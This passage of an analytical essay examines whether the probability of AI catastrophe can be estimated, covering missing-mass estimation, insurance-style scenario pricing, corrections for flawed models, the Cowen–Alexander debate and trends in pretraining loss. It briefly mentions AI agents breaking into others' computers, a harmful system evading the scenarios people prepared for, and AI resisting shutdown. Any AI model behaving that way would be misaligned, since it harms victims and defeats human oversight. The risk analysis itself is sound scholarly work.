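The argument doesn't apply to much of AI risk. Some dangers require no new knowledge, since AI agents have already broken into other organizations' computers. Popper also allowed for conditional predictions, such as what would happen if companies released a certain kind of system without testing it. And we can predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it is. In 1990 a mathematician could have given odds on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2000 without knowing how the proof would go. Human extinction is similar, because we can describe it today even if it comes about in a way nobody has imagined.

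Deutsch could reply that the mathematician's odds would have been a guess, because people don't produce ideas at a fixed rate, the way radium atoms decay. That may be true, and it would mean that catastrophe has no physical probability, or none we can discover, but people could still have credences about it.

People also have evidence about when to expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that people can predict that their awareness will grow even though they can't predict what they will become aware of. They learn from experience which kinds of situations have surprised them before. These tend to be novel or complicated, and new technology is a prime example. Early industrialists did not know that their methods would change the climate, and few people in the late 1960s foresaw that connecting computers the size of small houses would lead to the smartphone.

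Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp a catch-all that covers every possibility. But they think a person can give a credence to a "subjective catch-all", which stands for the things she suspects she may later be able to describe. They also consider a rule for such credences, called Awareness Reflection. Under this rule, if she expects to become more aware without changing in any other way, her credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later.

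Their example is a weather forecast in which you give 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to something else. The 0.2 fits the rule if you expect that, once you learn what the something else is, you are equally likely to give it 0.1 or 0.3. If you are sure you will end up at 0.3, you should move to 0.3 now. So if every review of AI risk has left an analyst more worried about unlisted routes to catastrophe, and she expects the next review to do the same, she should already be more worried. The rule requires her current credences to fit the ones she expects to have later, but it doesn't determine what credences she should start with.

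### Counting the kinds seen only once

Past surprises can sometimes supply a starting figure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now face a version of it when they decide how many more genomes they need to sequence to find the genetic variants they have missed. The Good-Turing estimate is

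chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of items seen.

Suppose investigators have recorded 100 AI incidents, and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has seen yet is then estimated at about 12%. This is because an incident picked at random from the 100 has a 12% chance of being of a different kind from all the other 99.

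The method estimates the total probability of unseen kinds without describing any of them, which the critics of the catch-all thought impossible. But it works only if the items are independent samples from a single distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states. Even then, the expected squared error can be as high as about 0.61 divided by the number of items, which for 100 incidents means a typical error of up to about 8 percentage points.

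AI incidents don't meet these conditions. Anthropic's four incidents were not independent, and the distribution changes as developers repair old faults and release more capable systems. The estimate also depends on how finely investigators sort the incidents. It is 100% if they treat every incident as its own kind, and 0% if they put them all under "an agent broke a restriction".

Even a perfect estimate would give only the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, not how severe it would be. Most new kinds may be harmless, and the hundred records, like a simple count of incidents, can't show what share would be catastrophes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) makes the related point that existing results of this kind give the total probability of all unseen outcomes, but not the probability of any particular one.

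### Writing scenarios and pricing them

People have imagined in detail many kinds of incident that nobody has seen, such as an epidemic that terrorists design with AI's help. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) therefore divide catastrophic events into three categories: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". They propose to shrink the last category by writing scenarios, then have insurance specialists put numbers on the scenarios.

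They take the idea from an exercise the US government already runs. Its terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' claims if a car bomb exploded in the centre of Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened, but the programme specified the street corner, time of day, wind, 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137.

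For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story. In one example from *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would then estimate the probability of the event and the losses it would cause. The agency would combine their figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the result and write another story. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work separately, so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story and give it a very low probability if it deserves one.

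The Atlanta exercise dealt mainly with losses, which insurers can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, so it is a precedent for estimating the losses from an AI disaster but not its probability. Underwriters estimating the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster would face the same lack of past cases as everyone else. A detailed story might still help them, since it breaks the disaster into steps they can judge one at a time.

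Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, each type of catastrophe strikes at random at an average rate λ and causes an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios notices an imagined type of catastrophe only with probability π. On average, her estimate for each type is therefore too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

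If one type of catastrophe strikes once a century on average and costs $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of noticing this type underestimates the loss by $4 billion a year on average. In the model, writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, and the benefit shrinks if the analyst who doesn't write them gradually improves anyway.

This result follows largely from the model's assumptions. The model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, since nobody knows the true figures. When Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses, they assume the mistakes average to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerated, an analyst who ignored their scenarios might be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues discuss the danger of overanxious estimates and acknowledge that without an actual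 catastrophe "there is no reality check".

They also admit that their method cannot remove the last category, because some events will stay unimagined however many scenarios people write. The model takes the risk from those events as given instead of estimating it. An agency could apply the Good-Turing method to scenarios from independent teams to see whether the writers were running out of ideas, but that would show only what those writers were likely to think of. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble what they already know. Working through many scenarios may also make analysts overconfident, so that they underestimate what is left.

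AI systems might make unimagined events more likely. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a system with harmful aims could learn which scenarios people have prepared for and do something else. They therefore recommend keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, although secrecy would make it harder for people to share what they know.

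## Which way should an estimate move if the model behind it may be wrong?

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can cover every route to disaster and still be wrong, because the reasoning behind it may contain a mistake. Some people think that doubting a model should make us less worried, and others think it should make us more worried. Either can be right, depending on what we would believe if we learned that the model was wrong.

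### The chance that an argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument may contain a mistake, so its figure is only the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, A is either true or false, so

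P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report's figure of one in a billion is only for P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

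Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate as low as one in a billion nearly always raises it, even though a flaw in the model could also mean that the true risk is lower, because almost any probability is higher than one in a billion. Doubt about a very high estimate lowers it for the same reason. In general, the adjusted estimate lies between the model's figure and the fallback, P(X given not A). The less someone trusts the model, the closer their estimate should be to the fallback.

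Another objection is that the method would make even dropping a pencil seem dangerous, since nobody can rule out that it will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out in any decision. They also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

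### Theory, model and calculation

To use the formula, a reader needs some idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. For a prediction of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity. The model includes the positions and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, and a decision about whether to include other planets. The calculation works out the result. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true, only adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons in atoms.

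Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. Correct arithmetic does not depend on the assumptions behind it, so

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C).

The best evidence on error rates concerns calculations. Ord and colleagues report that hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, and long arguments contain many calculations.

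For models and theories, they give examples instead of rates. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from its rate of heat loss. Nobody knew then that radioactive decay also heats the Earth, so the theory he relied on was inadequate.

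Retractions give a rough estimate of how often whole arguments are seriously flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this higher rate as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

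These figures are a good reason not to accept "one in a billion" as stated, but they don't measure how often arguments about AI fail. Most come from medicine, and many of the errors counted, such as a wrongly rounded number, would not overturn a conclusion.

For AI, the calculation is usually the part least likely to be wrong, because many forecasters only multiply a few probabilities together. Most of the doubt concerns the theory, such as whether very capable AI systems tend to seek power, and the model, such as how companies would respond to early warnings. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that her theory is adequate, an 88% chance that her model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99.9% chance that her arithmetic is correct. The chance that her whole argument is sound is then about 70%.

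### The effect on estimates of AI catastrophe

Here X is human extinction within fifty years, assuming that someone builds superhuman AI. All the numbers are for illustration only. One analyst's model gives a probability of 0.1% and another's gives 90%. Each model has a 70% chance of being sound, and both analysts have a fallback of 10%. Their revised estimates are

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.1%

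0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%.

The ratio of the higher estimate to the lower one has fallen from 900 to about 21, though neither analyst has learned anything new about AI. The table shows how the results change with the fallback.

| Fallback | Revised estimate if the model gives 0.1% | Revised estimate if the model gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 66% |
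| 50% | 15.1% | 78% |
| 80% | 24.1% | 87% |

With a 10% fallback, about 98% of the optimist's new estimate comes from the fallback and the rest from her model. Most of the pessimist's estimate still comes from his model. As long as he gives that model a 70% chance of being sound, his estimate can't fall below 63%, whatever fallback he uses.

The fallback is therefore the number that most needs justification, at least for low estimates. An analyst could base it on past cases, but Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave probabilities of extinction from 0.03% to 3.75%, depending on how he averaged the classes. The optimist's estimate would be 0.08% with the lower figure as the fallback and 1.2% with the higher one.

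Giving both analysts the same fallback is also a simplification, because the right fallback depends on how a model is likely to fail. If the optimist's model assumes that people can always switch a dangerous system off, finding out that they can't should make her more worried than she was before she built the model. The pessimist should be reassured if his model assumes that they can't and he finds out that they can.

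Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little for moderately high probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the argument behind an estimate is very unlikely to be flawed, but a 30% chance of a flaw makes a difference to almost any estimate. An estimate in the middle, such as Amodei's 10–25%, could move up or down, depending on whether the probability we would use if the argument were flawed is higher or lower.

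A second, independent argument can make the fallback less important. If two models each have a 30% chance of failing and both give 0.1%, the chance that both fail is 9%, and the optimist's estimate falls to about 1%. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, for example about how fast systems will improve, and if a shared assumption is wrong, both models fail.

### Can anyone estimate the chance that a model is wrong?

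Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their models, but they think the need to do so undermines the forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can use a model to estimate the probability that the same model is wrong, or the risk if it is. Anyone who makes the allowance therefore has to guess its size, however careful the rest of the calculation. Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully account for its own possible failure, and say that doing so would require a further argument at a higher level.

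The AI researcher Richard Ngo replies in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* that the allowance can be based on the kind of evidence behind a model instead of on the model's content. His examples are how long someone has thought about the topic and how many successful predictions they have made. The better this evidence is, the smaller the allowance should be.

This is a good answer to the charge that the allowance must be a pure guess. We can trust a weather model more than a new theory of history without understanding either, because meteorologists have checked their forecasts against the weather thousands of times. But while a poor record of predictions is a reason to distrust a model of AI risk, it doesn't show what the fallback should be, that is, how likely extinction is if the model fails. Even estimating the chance of failure requires deciding which other models to compare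 it with, so the reference class problem returns. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept Ngo's point and still say that a government can't justify the resulting number to a sceptic.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, an essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to raising tiny probabilities just because we feel unsure of them. He imagines someone who hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. She doesn't feel confident enough to give this a probability below one in a million, so she concludes that the donation will save 10⁴⁴ lives on average and is overwhelmingly valuable. She started out confused and ended up nearly certain of a surprising conclusion. She also can't apply the same minimum to every claim she feels unsure about, because two million mutually exclusive claims at one in a million each would have a total probability of 2, when the maximum is 1.

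Karnofsky prefers to compare several models of how much good an action would do, and to give the less certain ones less weight whatever their results. In the simplest case, where the errors are unrelated and follow a normal distribution, each model's weight is proportional to 1/u², where u is the standard deviation of its estimate. Suppose the estimated value of a new safety law is 100 units under a detailed model of AI risk, with a standard deviation of 50, and 0 based on general experience with such laws, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate from experience then gets 25 times as much weight as the one from the detailed model, and the combined estimate is about 4 units.

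Karnofsky's method deals with the value of actions rather than the probability of events, but his objection also applies to the one-in-a-thousand fallback in Ord and colleagues' example. They chose that number for illustration, and a reader who used one in a million instead would get about two in a billion, only double the report's figure. Ord and colleagues could answer that a very low fallback needs an argument as much as a high one. Karnofsky's method also depends on something like a fallback, because its result is close to what general experience suggests, and there is little experience with laws on superhuman AI.

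### Who should find doubt reassuring?

Two people can disagree about P(doom) simply because only one of them has allowed for errors in the model. Ngo distinguishes two norms. Under inside-view norms, people report what their model implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust the figure for flaws and gaps they can't identify in the model. Under the second norm, someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still give cooperation a 10% or 30% chance, because people are so bad at reasoning about such things. The name "Knightian" is slightly misleading, since Ngo puts a number on the adjustment, whereas Knightian uncertainty usually means that nobody can justify one.

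If the pessimist above says "90%", he may mean only that his model gives 90%. A listener who assumes he has allowed for the model being wrong will think he is claiming an incredible ability to see the future. The two may then spend the conversation arguing about forecasting and never discuss AI. Ngo recommends that speakers say which kind of number they are giving, or describe the model instead, for example by saying they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive.

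Whether Knightian norms lower an estimate of risk, and by how much, depends on the fallback. A commenter on Ngo's essay who writes as dxu points out that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if your fallback is reassuring. In the table, the pessimist's estimate falls from 90% to 66% with a fallback of 10%, but only to 87% with a fallback of 80%.

Some people do have a high fallback estimate. Another commenter expects many of their own ideas about advanced AI to be mistaken and is more pessimistic as a result, because a technology is hard to control when you can't predict basic facts about it. Similarly, few people would feel safer crossing a bridge if its engineers admitted that they didn't understand why it stayed up. But if a fortune-teller predicted that the bridge would collapse, doubts about fortune-telling would be a good reason to ignore the prediction. AI is like the unexplained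 bridge if safety requires getting something difficult right, and more like the fortune-teller's case if disaster requires an unusual series of events. Pessimists and optimists disagree about which of these is true, and uncertainty alone doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### Cowen and Alexander

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism". Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and he thinks people today are no better at predicting the long-term effects of AI. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, so the distant possibility of extinction, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", should not impress us much.

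Cowen also argues that clever people become so worried because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society would hold together after a great change. In his view, the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the danger is real.

Cowen argues that the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option. He says slowing down would give up large benefits, including help with other threats to humanity, and might let China take the lead. He does not infer from our ignorance that AI is safe, and he supports work on making AI systems follow human aims and has funded some of it.

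Scott Alexander argues in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen commits a fallacy by reasoning that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He compares AI to a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The situation would be radically uncertain, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless.

Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and rejects three candidates. The first is that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume AI won't either, but this depends on choosing a reassuring reference class. The second is that we should ignore a danger until someone proves it is real. He recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. The third is that if there are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one,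 its probability must be about 1%. He replies that, by this reasoning, we could make the starship safer just by thinking of more reasons for its visit.

Alexander is right that ignorance alone does not make a low probability of extinction reasonable, and Cowen's claim that the possibility should not impress us does require the probability to be fairly low. Every specific scenario is unlikely, including those in which people survive, but extinction could happen in many of them. If there are a hundred scenarios with a probability of 1% each, and everyone dies in thirty of them, the probability of extinction is 30%.

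But Alexander's summary leaves out much of Cowen's case. If the alternatives to developing AI are also dangerous, it may be reasonable to go ahead without believing AI is safe. Cowen's warning about pessimistic reasoning is also a fair reason to distrust a model that gives 90%. He is less convincing when he says the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, since this is the kind of long-term prediction he thinks nobody can make.

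Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, accepts that the uncertainty is enormous and puts little weight on any one scenario. He still wants reliable control over powerful AI, as he would over nuclear weapons, because failure could be catastrophic. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within twenty years at about 5%. He adds that a year earlier Cowen had thought nobody could predict when advanced AI would arrive, and that many of those who correctly expected rapid progress were now worried about the risks. Their success is evidence against the claim that nobody can predict anything about AI, but they predicted its progress, which is different from predicting its effects on the world.

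Cowen now seems willing to predict AI's progress. In a 2026 article for The Free Press, he wrote that not much could stop or significantly slow it. One can predict this and still be agnostic about the consequences, since someone in 1500 could have expected more printing presses without foreseeing the Wars of Religion.

He has also been asking people who fear AI for predictions that investors could act on, according to *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). Yglesias replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. This test can't settle the argument, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then very dangerous has the same reason to buy Nvidia as someone who expects it to become very powerful and make everyone rich.

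### Spreading belief evenly

Someone who takes radical agnosticism literally might give every outcome the same probability. This applies the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are treated as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as with Walley's bag of marbles, even though the principle seems fair to both sides.

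Suppose Nadia, the analyst with three routes to catastrophe, decides to ignore everything she knows about AI and spread her belief evenly. She could use any of these lists:

- Humans die out because of AI, or they don't. The probability of extinction is 1/2.
- Humans die out because of AI, survive but permanently lose control, or survive and keep control. The probability of extinction is 1/3.
- Humans die out because of a weapon made with AI, because AI systems seize control, or because AI systems start a war by mistake, or they don't die out because of AI. The probability of extinction is 3/4.

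If we treat each disaster in the last list as the only cause of extinction, every list covers all the possibilities without overlap. Nadia has no reason to prefer one list over another, and she can get almost any answer by splitting survival or extinction into more parts.

She might try to list only equally specific outcomes, but Alexander's starship example shows how hard this is. He asks whether "the aliens want to study us" counts as one scenario, just as a story does in which their religion requires them to bring gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years.

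Using a continuous scale instead of a list doesn't help either. Suppose Nadia knows only that the yearly probability of extinction from AI is constant and lies between 0.1% and 10%. If she spreads her belief evenly over that range, the chance that the yearly probability is above 1% is 9/9.9, or about 91%. But she could equally well describe the risk by the average wait until extinction, which lies between 10 and 1,000 years. A yearly probability above 1% means an average wait of less than 100 years, so if she spreads her belief evenly over the wait instead, the chance is 90/990, or about 9%.

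The principle works well for dice because we know that a die's six faces are alike and that none has an advantage when someone throws it. Nobody knows of a similar symmetry between human extinction and survival.

Alexander's rule of assigning 50% under total ignorance has the same fault as the argument he criticizes. He applies it to the claim that "bloxors are greeblic". But if bloxors could be only one of three things, greeblic or two equally mysterious alternatives, the rule would give each claim 50%, for a total of 150%.

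So if an analyst's model fails, ignorance alone doesn't justify a fallback estimate, whether 1% or 50%. In a policy brief on AI risk, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends instead that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose the evidence gives 20% support to a catastrophe and 30% support to its absence. The other 50% is uncommitted, so the probability lies somewhere between 20% and 70%. Unlike an even split of probability between outcomes, this range doesn't change when someone divides an outcome into smaller parts, though analysts still have to justify the 20% and the 30%.

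## Is AI development too chaotic to forecast?

A forecaster with exactly the right model can still fail to predict what happens, because small errors in her knowledge of the present may grow until they make her forecast useless. AI development may be like this. A lucky experiment or a quarrel between two executives could lead to a very different future, and nobody can keep track of all such events. The usual reply is that scientists can forecast the climate decades ahead even though they can't forecast the weather a month ahead.

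### How fast small errors grow

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A forecast of such a system is useful for roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

steps, where λ measures how fast errors grow. T is the forecast horizon. Because it depends on a logarithm, measuring the starting state much more precisely extends it only a little.

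A rule as simple as repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) can produce chaos. Errors double at each step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Starting at 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376. Starting at 0.300001 gives almost the same numbers at first, and after ten steps both sequences are at about 0.043. After twenty steps, the first is at 0.94 and the second is at 0.03. This agrees with the formula, since ln(1,000,000) / ln 2 is about 20. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would add only ten more steps.

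AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives a physical example of chaos in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Better instruments won't help, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom. We can still predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table.

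The rule for x has a predictable feature too. From almost any starting point, x spends about 20% of its time above 0.9 in the long run (the exact share is 1 − (2/π) arcsin √0.9, or about 0.205). We can't say where x will be after a thousand steps, but we can give a 20% probability that it will be above 0.9. So an event in a chaotic system can still have a probability. Similarly, meteorologists can't predict individual storms more than about two weeks ahead, but they know that July in Paris will be warmer than January.

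The long-run share is reliable only while the rule stays the same. If someone changes the 4 to 3.3, x can never exceed 0.825, so the share of time above 0.9 falls to zero. AI developers and governments often change how they build and regulate AI, so even a reliable past average might not apply to the future.

### When early accidents last

In some systems, chance events early on have permanent effects, which is called path dependence. The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from one half to two thirds, but the thousandth draw changes the share of red balls by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles towards a value that depends mostly on the early draws. Before the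 first draw, every final share is equally likely.

Suppose someone watches an urn for ten thousand draws and sees the share of red settle at 70%. She can predict the share of red in that urn's later draws very well. But another urn with the same rule might settle at 15%, and she can't learn from one urn's history how much urns differ. Someone who knows the rule can calculate, before the first draw, that the share of red has a 10% chance of ending above 90%. With AI, we have one history and nobody knows the rule. Path dependence is therefore a reason to doubt that we can estimate the probability of catastrophe, rather than a reason to think that no such probability exists.

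AI development seems closer to the urn than to the weather in at least one respect, since a few firms and governments make most of the important choices. If thousands of small firms were developing advanced AI independently, their good and bad luck would largely cancel out. With only a handful of firms, one firm's luck can change the total. The blogger nostalgebraist gives an example in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. The best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that the scores of OpenAI's models began rising faster then, but those of Anthropic's models did not until late 2025.

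Different histories could still lead to the same outcome. For example, if most very capable AI systems would seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever goals their developers gave them, the particular path of AI development would matter little.

### Easy and hard predictions

The best-known defence of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They don't claim to know how events will unfold. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting when a technology will arrive is a hard call, and predicting whether an ice cube will melt in hot water is an easy one. Quirk praises their lottery ticket example in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows how you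 will pick your numbers or which numbers will come up, but all this uncertainty supports a very confident prediction that you won't win.

Yudkowsky had earlier used chess to make a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat a weaker player. Yudkowsky and Soares think people facing a superintelligent AI would be like the weaker player, who should expect to lose even though he can't say which move will beat him.

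These examples show that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. But each prediction has a basis that a doubter could check. Physicists understand how heat melts ice, the lottery's organizers publish the odds, and Kasparov played thousands of games. Chess ratings turn such records into forecasts. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and anyone can compare that figure with the results.

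We also need to know that Kasparov is trying to win and that his opponent loses if he does. One of the main disagreements is over whether AI systems would have aims that conflict with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would, but the chess example only assumes it. A sceptic could just as easily use the lottery example, comparing catastrophe to the winning ticket because it requires an unlikely combination of events.

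### What climate scientists have

Climate scientists have three advantages over people who forecast AI. They know from the law of conservation of energy that the Earth must warm if it absorbs more energy than it radiates, whatever individual storms do. They have more than a century of thermometer readings, and ice cores that go back hundreds of thousands of years. They can also run a simulation many times with slightly different starting weather and see which results recur. Even so, their forecasts depend on assumptions about how much carbon dioxide people will emit, because physics doesn't determine that.

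Nobody has found a conservation law for AI development or can rerun the past ten years to see whether OpenAI would still have released ChatGPT. But forecasters can look for an aggregate measure of the field that changes steadily even though individual events are unpredictable, and pretraining loss is one of the best candidates.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability p that it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for N tokens, we calculate

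loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from this kind of training, so progress in this training is the key to understanding the whole field. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. At first sight it resembles a temperature record, because it tracks one simple quantity measured the same way for years.

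In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

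Anyone who extended the old line at the end of 2025 was badly wrong, despite having more than three years of data. The new line can't continue for long either. From a loss of 0.76, it would reach zero in about five years, and a model with zero loss would have to predict every token of unseen code with certainty.

How long the fast progress lasts depends on its cause, which is disputed. AI systems may now be helping to improve their successors, in which case progress could stay fast or speed up further. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) instead suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, much of the break reflects one company's troubles and recovery. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear, partly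 because Anthropic had kept improving while OpenAI's loss was fairly flat.

The break could also be partly a measurement error. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

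### Do the other measures agree?

Other broad measures of AI ability often don't change with loss, as they should if loss were to AI what average temperature is to climate. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of capabilities shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Loss doesn't reflect that gain because developers measure loss before that stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains.

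The capability measures have also had breaks in trend. Epoch AI found that three of the four it studied had sped up, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. It thinks AI assistance probably drove much of the speedup but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

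One of the three measures that sped up is METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in each. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

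An estimate that hardly depends on the method of analysis is useful to a forecaster, but Epoch AI found that the doubling time itself has changed. It is also hard to say what time horizons measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend may not carry over to ordinary work either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolations from such tests overstated the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google.

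Some aggregates in AI are regular enough to be useful, but none are as dependable as the climate's. A forecaster who uses them should allow for breaks in the trend. Suppose that at the end of 2025 she had given a 90% chance to the old rate of improvement in loss and a 10% chance to the new one. She would have expected a fall of about 0.035 over the next year, over 50% more than the old trend implied, and would have been less surprised by what happened. But she would have had to choose the 10% by judgment, because OpenAI's record contained no earlier break of that size.

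### From capability to catastrophe

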